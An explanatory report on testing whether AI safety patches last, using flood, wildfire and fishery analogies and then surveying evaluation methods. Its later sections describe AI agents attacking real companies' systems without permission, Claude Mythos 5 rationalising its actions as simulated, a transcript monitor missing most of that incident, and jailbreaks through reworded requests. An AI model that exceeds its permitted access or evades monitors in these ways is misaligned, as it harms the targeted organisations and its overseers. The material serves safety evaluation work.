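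Jin and Lee also argue that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems. Their theorem, adapted from earlier work, shows that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some mistaken beliefs would make a disastrous policy look optimal. This proves that such mistakes are possible, but it doesn't prove that people will make them. Jin and Lee have better practical evidence, which is that new jailbreaks often appear within days of an update to a model's safeguards. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't show that testing makes a model more resistant to unfamiliar attacks. Jin and Lee acknowledge that designing methods to increase this resistance is an open problem.

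Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2AI*, cite Holling and propose AI that is both resistant to known threats and resilient to unforeseen ones. A revised version appeared at a major machine learning conference as *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World* (2026). In their design, a fast model filters out obvious dangers and a slower one reasons about difficult cases. Both train against a "safety wind tunnel", in which one component generates attacks and another evaluates the responses. New attacks from real use feed into the tunnel.

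Sun and colleagues support the design with a proof by induction. It assumes that developers can build one system that meets a defined safety standard, and that some method can always upgrade a safe system into another safe system, so every later system is safe. The proof is valid, but almost all the difficulty lies in meeting the second assumption. If each upgrade had a 99% chance of preserving safety (an invented figure), the chance of preserving it through 100 upgrades would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The design partly allows for this with a procedure that halts an unsafe system and rebuilds it from a verified checkpoint, but this helps only if someone notices the failure in time. The models also train against the wind tunnel's judge, so the judge can't serve as a held-out test.

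Other proposals prepare society for a model's failures rather than changing the model. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post that draws on a paper its author co-wrote, divides such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. If an AI system could send convincing scam emails automatically, governments could enforce laws against doing so (avoidance), email providers could improve their spam filters (defence), and insurers could compensate the victims (remedy). These measures would also work against models from developers who never patch anything, which is an advantage over most of what AI companies can do themselves.

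The post's evidence comes from cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, and the post credits seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The post doesn't separate the effects of these factors, and the research on risk compensation shows how difficult that is. Cars also took most of a century to spread, and the post concedes that AI is spreading much faster.

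In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what would happen if an AI system escaped human control. In the worst cases, governments might have to shut down data centres, networks or even the power supply, which could cut off food and medicine for billions of people. He recommends keeping shutdown possible, for example with physical power-station switches that no software can override, and helping people survive it with more secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity.

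The second kind also makes leaders more willing to act. Suppose an escaped AI would do 1,000 units of damage, and a shutdown would prevent all of it but do 100 units itself. A leader who wants to minimise expected damage should order the shutdown only if the chance that the AI has escaped is above 10%. If better food reserves and backup power reduce the shutdown's damage to 40 units, the threshold falls to 4%.

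This resembles risk compensation, since leaders would take a drastic step more readily once it was safer. There would be more false alarms, and their total damage would rise if they became more than 2.5 times as common. But expected damage overall would still fall as long as leaders judged the chances correctly, because they would shut down on weaker evidence only when that was worth it.

Gruetzemacher presents an untested framework. He calls resilience politically easier than slowing AI development, yet he reports that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe. He leaves out how to detect and verify that an AI has escaped, so leaders cannot use his framework to estimate the probability that one has, on which their decision would depend.

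## Floods, fires and fisheries: what protection did to later losses

Holling and Meffe's sequence, in which successful control attracts investment and ends in a crisis, is easiest to check on rivers. A levee, an embankment that keeps floodwater off the land behind it, stops small floods but not the largest ones. People may build more on that land because it usually stays dry, a pattern called the levee effect. Researchers have also looked for ways firefighting and fisheries management might make later losses worse.

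### Gilbert White's original claim

Writers usually trace the levee effect to the American geographer Gilbert White, who wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that floods are acts of God, but "flood losses are largely acts of man". He blamed most of the losses on people moving onto flood plains, the low land that rivers cover when they overflow. He estimated that floods in the United States destroyed at least $75 million of property and killed about 83 people a year.

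White complained mainly about who paid. The federal government paid most of the cost of flood protection and much of the cost of relief, and Congress did not require towns to restrict building in return. White thought this tacitly encouraged people to settle on flood plains. Insurance would discourage them, because owners would have to pay something for the advantages of living by a river.

White was less worried about levees themselves. In 1945 he wrote that levees in cities "apparently do not cause major changes" in land use and tend to discourage dense building on the land they leave unprotected. He counted denser use of protected land as a benefit. The US Army Corps of Engineers later credited him with demonstrating that flood control can increase damage by leading unsuspecting people to develop the land behind it, which is a stronger claim than he had made about levees.

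White later led a University of Chicago group that studied how cities were spreading over flood plains. By then, the country had spent $4 billion in 21 years on reducing flood danger, according to Resources for the Future's *The rush to build below the flood marks*. The continued building fits the levee effect, but it doesn't show how much people would have built without the protection.

### An invented levee

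Suppose a town has 100 units of property on a flood plain, and each year there is a 2% chance of a flood that destroys all of it. The expected loss is 2 units a year. A levee cuts the chance to 0.5%, and people then build more behind it.

| Invented example | Yearly chance of a flood | Property at risk | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Levee, no new building | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 |
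| Levee, property doubles | 0.5% | 200 | 1.0 |
| Levee, property grows fourfold | 0.5% | 400 | 2.0 |
| Levee, property grows fivefold | 0.5% | 500 | 2.5 |

The levee cuts the chance of a flood to a quarter, so if property grows fourfold, the expected loss is the same as it was without the levee. If property grows fivefold, the expected loss is higher, and a single flood destroys five times as much.

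But property growing by 3% a year takes about 47 years to quadruple to 400 units. Until then the levee reduces the expected loss every year, and the added later losses don't cancel its total savings until about year 80. A town that replaced the levee with something better before then would never reach that point.

Only the growth that the levee causes counts against it, so the comparison also depends on how much property would have grown without it. If property would have doubled anyway, the expected loss without a levee would be 4.0 units, and the levee would still reduce the town's expected loss even with 500 units behind it.

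Finally, people build near rivers for good reasons. In the last row, the extra loss is 0.5 units a year on 400 units of new property, or 0.125% of that property's value. If building there instead of uphill is worth more than that each year, the town gains overall, leaving aside the cost of the levee. This is why White could count denser building as a benefit. The case for building there is weaker if the flood also kills people or if the town could not recover from losing everything at once.

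### The WetTown model

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, modelled how a town and a river affect each other over 2,000 years. Their imaginary town, WetTown, starts as a village two kilometres from the water. It grows by up to 2% a year, faster the closer it is to the river. After a flood, residents become more aware of the danger. They may move away, and they raise their levees if they can afford to and the flood did more damage than the work would cost. Raising the levees halves the shock of the flood, because people feel safer. Awareness of the danger halves in about 15 years, and the town drifts back towards the river.

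The model includes a physical effect too. Levees stop a river from spreading out, so they make the water higher. White had already described this on the Illinois and Yazoo rivers, where neighbouring districts built levees in competition and raised flood levels by several feet. Di Baldassarre and colleagues also cite measurements from 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa that found large increases. In WetTown, a levee of height H adds half its own height to a flood. If the water would have risen W metres above the banks without a levee, it gets over the levee when

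W + 0.5 × H > H

and the share of the town it destroys is

1 − exp(−(W + 0.5 × H) / (0.01 × D))

where D is the distance of the town from the river in metres. A levee 4 metres high therefore keeps out only floods that would have risen 2 metres or less. The table applies the formulas to two invented floods.

| Share of the town destroyed | Flood of 1.9 m | Flood of 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| No levee, town 2,000 m away | 9% | 14% |
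| Levee of 4 m, town 2,000 m away | 0% | 22% |
| Levee of 4 m, town 1,000 m away | 0% | 39% |

The simulations followed the same pattern. WetTown had few floods when levees were cheap, but some were catastrophic. When levees cost too much to build, every high water flooded the town but did less damage each time.

It is less clear that levees left WetTown worse off. If the levees lost half their height over 200 years, the town with cheap levees grew the least in the long run. But if they lost only 5%, that town grew the most, even though its rare floods were more destructive.

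The model can't prove that levees have these effects, because its designers built in both the forgetting and the rise in water levels. They call it an "educated hypothesis". Their real-world example is a single town, Occhiobello on the Po in Italy, picked because it fits the model. Its population and the height of its levees rose together for decades. In 1951 a levee failed, and the flood interrupted the town's growth far more drastically than the Second World War had. People then built higher levees, and the population started growing again.

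### Building and risk behind real levees

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked beyond single towns in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, using a national levee database to study how levee construction relates to urban growth on American flood plains. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, their account of the method, they explain that the effect of levees was hard to isolate because cities grow for many reasons, levees are scattered and data are limited. They therefore developed a method that combines evidence at several scales.

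Even a strong link between levees and growth could run in either direction. White described a federal rule that approved flood protection when its benefits seemed to exceed its costs. Under such a rule, a growing town is more likely to get a levee because it has more property to protect. Faster growth behind levees may therefore partly reflect the government's choice to build them where towns were already growing.

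Levees can increase some people's risk even if nothing new is built behind them. The Sny levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farms, according to UC Davis. But up to a third of the homes behind it, and 22% of the commercial buildings, face a higher risk of damage than they would without levees, because the flooding is so severe when a levee fails. The system is probably still worth having overall.

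There is also evidence that people can avoid the levee effect. Ding and colleagues' title refers to its reversal. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports on two papers that found less building on flood plains than many people expect. Miyuki Hino, who worked on both, says Americans still build a lot there, but that avoiding such building is "doable". Her findings cover flood plains in general, not only land behind levees.

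White found an early example in Ohio, where the Miami Conservancy District owned the land that its reservoirs flooded when rivers ran high and rented it to farmers. The farmers put every permanent building above the highest level the water could reach, and paid rent only in years when the land was dry enough to farm. More recently, authorities in California and the Netherlands have lowered or removed some levees to give rivers more room.

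### Fires that firefighters can't stop

Putting out a fire leaves behind whatever it would have burned. Dead wood and undergrowth build up, and the next fire has more fuel. Kreider and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, describe a second effect, which they call the suppression bias and which would occur even if fuel never built up. Firefighters are best at stopping mild fires in moderate weather, so the fires that escape them tend to be severe. In *The fire suppression bias*, the researchers report that the US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres. The 1% that escape account for 98% of the burned area. (Kreider's article for general readers, Discover's *Fighting every wildfire ensures the big fires are more extreme*, puts the share that escape at 2%.)

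In the researchers' simulations, trying to put out every fire made the remaining ones more severe on average and made the burned area grow faster over time. Over a human lifespan, the suppression bias had a larger effect than either fuel build-up or climate change alone. But suppression still reduced the total area burned, according to the University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* (2024).

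An invented example shows how all of this can be true at once. Mild fires kill 10% of the trees where they burn and severe fires kill 80%. Firefighters prevent 90% of the mild burning and 10% of the severe burning.

| Invented example | Acres burned mildly | Acres burned severely | Average share of trees killed | Total killed, in acres' worth of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firefighting | 800 | 200 | 24% | 240 |
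| Firefighting | 80 | 180 | 58% | 152 |

The average fire is now more than twice as deadly to trees, but fewer trees die. If a hotter climate then doubles the severe burning, the burned area without firefighting grows by 20%, from 1,000 acres to 1,200. With firefighting it grows much faster, by 69%, but only from 260 acres to 440.

The suppression bias alone therefore doesn't show that firefighting makes a forest lose more trees. That happens only if enough fuel builds up or if the mild fires would have done some good. In the example, extra fuel would have to increase the severely burned area by about 61%, from 180 acres to 290, before firefighting killed more trees than it saved. Kreider and colleagues recommend letting fires burn in low and moderate conditions where this is safe, which would reduce both the bias and the fuel.

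The effect of suppression also depends on the strategy firefighters use. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* found that, in simulations of a Mediterranean landscape, an opportunistic strategy reduced the burned area by only 9–11%, while the strongest active strategy reduced it by up to about 89%. Large fires accounted for 82–85% of the burned area without firefighting and a smaller share under the strongest strategy. These figures measure area, not severity, so they don't contradict Kreider's results, but they suggest that strong enough suppression can stop large fires as well as small ones.

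### Steady catches and sudden collapses

People who live off a fishery want a steady catch, so managers have reason to reduce how much it varies from year to year. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) used computer models to study how this affects the safe range, which is how much fishing, pollution or grazing an ecosystem can take without collapsing into a worse state.

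One model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The lake stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre flows into it each year. Above 1.84 grams it turns murky and fills with algae, and between the two it goes through cycles. A simulated manager runs a sewage plant and slightly raises or lowers its discharge to offset recent shocks. This reduces variation in water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increases it over longer periods. The lake also leaves its clear state at lower levels of pollution than it does without these adjustments.

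Similarly, in the fishery model, smoothing either the environmental shocks or the catch made the fish population collapse at a lower rate of fishing than it otherwise would have. In a third model, ranchers controlled woody plants to keep the supply of grass steady, and it then took fewer cattle to make the grass collapse. When they instead reduced the slow swings and accepted larger fast ones, grass stayed plentiful at every number of cattle tested.

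Slow swings are dangerous because they group bad years together. Suppose, in an invented fishery, that the stock makes up half of any shortfall each year, each bad year adds 10 units to the shortfall, and the stock collapses if the shortfall exceeds 16. Three bad years that alternate with good ones bring the shortfall to 10, 12.5 and then about 13, so the stock survives. Three in a row bring it to 10, 15 and then 17.5, and the stock collapses. A manager who spreads each shock over several years to make it less noticeable also makes it more likely to overlap with the next one.

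Engineers have a law for this trade-off in simple linear systems. If a controller reduces variance at some frequencies, the variance must rise at others, so that the sum of its logarithms across frequencies stays the same. With three equally wide frequency bands, halving the variance in the two fast ones quadruples it in the slow one. Carpenter and colleagues call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. They acknowledge that ecosystems, which are not linear, have no equally complete theory.

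Smoothing can also hide an approaching collapse. Ecosystems often fluctuate more as they approach a threshold, and a manager who suppresses the fluctuations loses that warning. In the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia, the irrigation system coped well with swings in the weather and in the market for farmers' most valuable crops, but it also made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a threshold.

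The main results come only from models, so they show that smoothing can shrink the safe range, not how often it has done so in real fisheries. In the version where the manager smoothed the catch, the average catch also rose slightly, which explains part of the earlier collapse. Carpenter and colleagues did not test the kind of rule that cuts the catch sharply whenever the stock falls.

### When protection backfires

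These cases point to four conditions under which protection can make later losses worse.

| Condition | Example | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The protection increases exposure | People build behind a levee | Limits on building, or insurance that owners pay for |
| Beyond its design limit, the protection makes the damage worse | Water is deeper when a levee fails | More room for the river |
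| The hazard builds up because the protection works | Fuel collects in a forest without mild fires | Letting mild fires burn where it is safe |
| People forget past losses | A town drifts back towards the river | Reminders that don't depend on another disaster |

One of the first three can be enough. The Sny levees put some homes at greater risk through their design limit alone, and the invented levee backfires only because of new building. Forgetting does damage only by leading people to increase their exposure or neglect their defences.

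Growing exposure has the clearest counterpart in AI. If a patch cut a chatbot's failure rate to a quarter of its previous level but also caused use to grow fourfold, the number of failures would stay the same. ChatGPT's growth in 2025 had many other causes, so most of it would have happened without any particular patch. The concern is greater when a safeguard makes a release possible, as OpenAI's restrictions on hacking probably did for GPT-6 Astra.

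AI safeguards also have design limits. When a levee fails, the water behind it may be deeper than it would have been with no levee, but when a filter misses a harmful request, the model is usually about as dangerous as it would have been without the filter. People are no worse off for having had the filter unless they have come to rely on it. A patch that changes the model itself can leave people worse off, since some training methods have made models worse in situations the developers didn't test. Unlike levees, filters also face attackers who look for gaps and can share what they find.

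It is hard to find anything in AI that builds up the way fuel does in a forest when firefighters put out fires. More capable models are a growing hazard, but they would mostly keep arriving whether or not anyone patched the current ones. Stopping a chatbot from flattering its users doesn't make it flatter them more later. The closest counterpart is probably safety debt, if each new patch makes it harder to fix the root cause. The waterbed effect seems even less likely to apply, since nobody has shown that an AI model's failures carry over from one year to the next as a shortage of fish does.

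The suppression bias has a counterpart in AI safety. Patches will tend to remove mild and familiar failures first, so the remaining incidents will be more serious on average, even if every patch is beneficial. Higher average severity therefore does not by itself show that patches are backfiring. Testing for that requires comparing total harm with the harm that would have occurred without them.

AI developers could plausibly forget past incidents, though nobody seems to have measured this. Staff leave, and managers turn to the next release. Official warnings may not substitute well for experience. In one survey of 400 people in flood-prone areas, cited by Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 90% named past floods as the main reason they were aware of the risk, and only 5% mentioned official information. *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2015) points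 out that governments often introduce warning systems and new land-use plans just after a flood, while the levee effect develops when floods stop. A town can't repeat its last flood to test a new levee, but AI developers can turn an incident into a test and run it on every later model, as Anthropic began to do with its replicas of the 2026 security incidents.

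## Testing whether a fix lasts

Replaying an old incident on a new model shows whether the model still fails in that situation, but not whether the developer has removed the cause. To test that, she has to look for the failure in situations where she didn't train against it, in later versions of the model, and at rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. These tests all compare the patched model with something else, and a poor choice of comparison can make a temporary fix look permanent.

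### Held-out tests

The simplest method is to set some tests aside before work on the patch begins. The developer measures the failure rate before and after the patch, on both the tests she trained against and the ones she set aside. If the patch fixes the root cause, the failure rate should drop by a similar amount on both, even if the held-out tests provoke the failure in a different way.

Whoever builds the patch must not see the held-out tests. In work by Chen and colleagues, AI agents repaired ten alignment failures. The researchers never mentioned the held-out benchmark in the agents' instructions and used the operating system to block the agents from accessing its data.

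A test can stop being held out even if nobody trains on it, because researchers may use it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to try on larger models and in Petri audits, so for that choice they treat only Petri as an untouched test. Their held-out results for the top-ranked methods are unaffected, because they ranked the methods using only the agents' own benchmarks.

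The best of several scores is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 patches on 200 prompts each, and every patch has a true pass rate of 70%. Chance alone moves each score by about 3 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 76% on average. On a fresh test, that patch would probably score about 70%.

Once a developer has trained on a held-out test, passing it is no longer evidence of a lasting fix. The test is still worth running, because a failure would show that the patch has stopped working. But the developer needs a new held-out test to replace it, so it makes sense to write several at the start and use them one at a time. Anthropic's replicas of its 2026 security incidents will probably need replacing too, because they are now a standard part of its testing before release, and developers who see the scores will be tempted to adjust training until the scores improve.

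### Retesting after more training

To measure how much of a patch survives further training, a developer can give the same training to two copies of a model, one with the patch and one without.

| Invented example | Failure rate before further training | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 40% | 30% |
| With the patch | 5% | 25% |

The patch lowered the failure rate by 35 points at first but by only 5 points after the further training, so about a seventh of its benefit remained. A developer without the second copy might compare the final 25% with the original 40% and credit the patch with a 15-point reduction, even though ten of those points came from the further training. If a fix addresses the root cause, most of the original gap should remain after further training.

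Running the same test at several stages of training is cheaper than training a second copy of a flagship model. Anthropic did this for biased reasoning, one of the two faults in its September 2026 assessment. Claude Opus 5's average score on the company's ten-point scale improved from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.9 midway and 1.7 near the end. But a second measure, the share of training episodes with milder biased reasoning, stayed between 2.5% and 2.7% throughout. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the two measures are related. A developer with only one of them could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

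Retesting on a larger model shows whether a repair method still works as models grow. A root-cause fix should reduce the failure by a similar proportion in both models. The comparison can mislead if the larger model is no stronger in the abilities that would make the failure dangerous. Chen and colleagues also had agents spend a week repairing all ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents succeeded, but again by training the models towards the Petri scores themselves.

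### Multi-turn audits

Many benchmarks consist of single questions, so a model can pass them and still give way when a user persists. Multi-turn audits can reveal this. Chen and colleagues used Petri to compare the repaired and untrained models over one, three and five turns. If a fix addresses the root cause, the score should stay good as the conversation gets longer. If the score is good after one turn but bad after five, the patch has probably taught the model to handle only the opening request.

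Because the auditing model reacts to what the tested model writes, two models never get quite the same conversation. The auditing model also tries to provoke the failure, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often users will encounter it.

Five turns is also short for an AI agent. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The company is adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as specified, and settings with several agents.

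### Replaying a transcript with edited evidence

Anthropic also used a method called resampling to study why its models had misbehaved. Its researchers cut a transcript off just before a harmful action, edited the evidence in it, and had the model continue it many times. Another model graded whether each continuation still included the action. They compared the results with continuations of the unedited transcript.

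In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's system in about 69% of continuations. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A banner saying access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firmer note in the user's turn reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission, so a patch that taught it to recognise real companies would probably have achieved little.

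Resampling can also show that a model's statements and actions have diverged. At one point in the Mythos 5 transcript, the model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11% of continuations, and stronger evidence that it was real raised this to about 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of continuations with or without the new evidence, but a test that scored only what it wrote would have recorded a large improvement.

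Some patches are instructions, and resampling can show how quickly they weaken. A reminder to Mythos 5 to stay within the task's scope worked in 90% of continuations when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Even a five-turn audit might miss this decline if the instruction came near the end.

To test a patch, a developer would run the old and patched models from the same point in a transcript. If the patch fixed the root cause, the patched model should stop whenever it lacks permission, no matter how the transcript conveys this. The developer would need to sample many continuations, because a single good one may be luck. For example, one of Anthropic's internal models stopped its attack after recognising a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays.

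The edit itself can change the result. When researchers began that model's reasoning with a neutral sentence of their own, it stopped in 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% without an edit, so a fair comparison should include both neutrally edited and unedited replays. Misbehaviour earlier in the transcript may also encourage more. And a newer model has to continue from actions it didn't choose. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of one transcript and in almost none of another. Anthropic warns that these replays may not reliably predict what its newer models would do if they faced the situation from the start.

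### Examining the model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If a patch has removed the cause of a failure, the activations that used to precede the failure should change along with the output. If the model behaves well but its activations look the same as before in the situations that used to trigger the failure, the patch may have only suppressed the failure without removing its cause.

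Anthropic used two tools to interpret activations, though its aim was to explain the incidents rather than to test a patch. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of plain English. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word, such as "perhaps". The researchers looked for places where these readings disagreed with what the model wrote.

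There was weak evidence that Mythos 5 doubted its surroundings were simulated even when it said they were. It explicitly described them as simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the autoencoder described its activations as containing signs of a real environment. The template lens picked up words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. But the autoencoder can make things up. It may also have only been summarising the text when it described the model as "building a justification for continuing", because the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

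A comparison group helps with this problem. For the internal model, the researchers found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. They found no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. A developer testing a patch would need similar comparisons and would have to check that her tools still worked on the patched model, because training can change how a model represents an idea.

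Anthropic most trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and activation analysis, whose results depend heavily on details of the setup. This ranking may not suit patches, which can change what a model says without changing what it does. In July, Anthropic relied on written reasoning when it reported that its models had believed they were in a simulation, and it later regretted making such strong claims. Its advice to trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates applies well to patches.

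### What zero failures can show

A patched model may pass every test because its failures have become too rare to appear. Suppose it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

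p ≈ 3 / n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a completely clean test would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Expected failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

In OpenAI's study of anti-scheming training, the trained o4-mini did not misgrade anything in 2,800 runs of one evaluation, according to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026). The true rate could still be as high as about 0.11%. It may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show this.

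The bound is too low if the trials are not independent. Anthropic's test of biased reasoning ran 12 scenarios five times each. If a model passed all 60 runs and they were independent, the bound would be about 5%. If all five runs of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 12 independent trials, and the bound would be 22%. The bound also doubles if the judge misses half of all failures.

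Rare failures also make it hard to tell whether a patch has helped. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small model to write code that compares secret passwords safely. Running either the original or the trained model 2,000 times usually produced no failures. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that training had made the failure rarer. Differences between such low failure rates can still matter. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that the estimated failure rates of models that all answered more than 99.9% of a set of mathematics questions correctly still differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

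### Forecasting rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate low failure rates without running millions of trials. A model can give many different answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a failure, even if the first answer is harmless. The most dangerous prompts in a small test can help predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

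If p is a prompt's probability of producing the failure, its score is

score = −ln(−ln p)

The researchers plot the ten highest test scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is, fit a straight line to them, and extend it to rarer prompts. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. In the invented example below, a developer has tested 1,000 prompts and the factor is one half.

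| Invented example: number of prompts | Worst prompt's chance of producing the failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 1% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 32% (forecast) |

The developer would probably see no failures in her test, yet she could expect some users to find prompts that often cause them. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a small test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. They tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the number of prompts they had evaluated, and a popular chatbot might need a forecast for a million times the number.

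The method assumes that the scores of rarer prompts continue along the same line and that the test contains the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give an example of how the second assumption can fail. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompts, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A narrow patch could make the forecast less accurate still by lowering the scores of common prompts while leaving unusual ones as dangerous as before.

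Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a password-guarding game and a simple grid world, this reduced the squared error of forecasts on new tasks by factors of 14 to 60, without increasing the worst-case risk. Because this method makes the forecast part of the training, a developer would need to check the forecasts on kinds of input not used in that training.

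Another approach, called importance sampling, uses a less safe version of the model to produce failures more often. If the real model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a certain harmful answer and the unsafe one has a 1 in 10 chance, a thousand runs of the unsafe model produce about 100 harmful answers. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure because the real model is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The estimate is therefore 0.1 failures in 1,000 runs, or 1 in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

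Reichherzer and colleagues developed a version that suits patches particularly well because it uses the models from before and after training. They calculate how the patch changed the probability of each next word, then reverse that change and exaggerate it until the failure is common enough to count. In an invented example, the model fails 10% of the time three steps beyond the unpatched version, and each step back towards the patched version makes failures ten times rarer. The estimated failure rate is then 0.01% for the unpatched model and 0.001% for the patched one, which is one step further back.

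In tests with about 1,000 graded runs per measurement, 37 of 41 such estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Importance sampling did worse on some longer pieces of code, where the unsafe version rarely made the same mistakes as the real model. In one case its estimate was nearly 80 times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues' method also made two large errors, one about eight times too low and the other five times too high. The tests covered only one family of fine-tuned models, with fixed prompts and short programming tasks.

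Related methods differ mainly in where they look for failures. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) also uses mixtures of a model and a less safe variant. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the less safe variant and takes more samples from partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) extrapolates from the model's activations, so it doesn't need to find an example of the failure.

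### Why tests may not represent use

More trials make an estimate more precise only for situations like the ones in the test. Real users phrase their requests in ways that developers don't expect. Angell and colleagues had one model reword harmful requests to another, without trying to trick it. One rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. It was the most effective of 25 rewordings, so the typical effect was smaller.

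Users can also repeat a request, so a test with one answer per prompt doesn't measure what a persistent user can get. When Angell and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 each of 313 harmful requests once, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they repeated each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

Other differences come from the test environment. It may lack the finished product's filters, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is in use, or it may lack the tools and long tasks that make failures possible. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that failures that were rare in training can become much more common when people deliberately attack a model or when its learned goals generalise badly.

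Developers can reduce the mismatch by building tests from past conversations or a small trial release. Jones and colleagues suggest both, but note that a trial release doesn't account for changes over time. People may start using a model differently because a patch has made it more reliable, and tests built from earlier conversations won't cover the new uses.

### Following a fix after release

A developer can monitor real conversations with the patched model for the old failure. To estimate how many failures occur, she needs to know what share her monitor catches. If she plants known failures and the monitor finds 60% of them, 12 confirmed failures in real use suggest about 20 in total. A lasting fix should keep the estimated total low as use grows and changes.

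This calculation works only if the planted failures resemble the real ones. In an Anthropic test, a monitor that the company runs on stored transcripts flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A patch that changes how a model explains its actions could therefore reduce the number of failures the monitor flags without making failures less common.

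Searches of old transcripts can miss incidents too. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth only after staff noticed a missing set of transcripts while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as severe.

Incident reports let other developers test their own models for the same failure. A useful report would give the model version, its instructions and tools, what the model did, and how often it does the same thing when researchers repeat the situation. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. Companies should publish the facts quickly but be slower to name a cause. Anthropic, for example, regretted its July claims.

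Developers should repeat their tests on a schedule, and after any further training or change of tools. Suppose a patch has reduced a failure rate to 1%, and the developer runs 300 fresh trials every month. She expects about three failures, and investigates if there are seven or more. She has about a 99% chance of noticing that month if the rate has risen to 5%, but only about a 39% chance if it has risen to 2%. Even if nothing has changed, she has about a 3% chance of a false alarm each month, and about a one in three chance of at least one over a year. She should therefore repeat the test before concluding that the patch has failed, and add up results over several months to detect slower changes.

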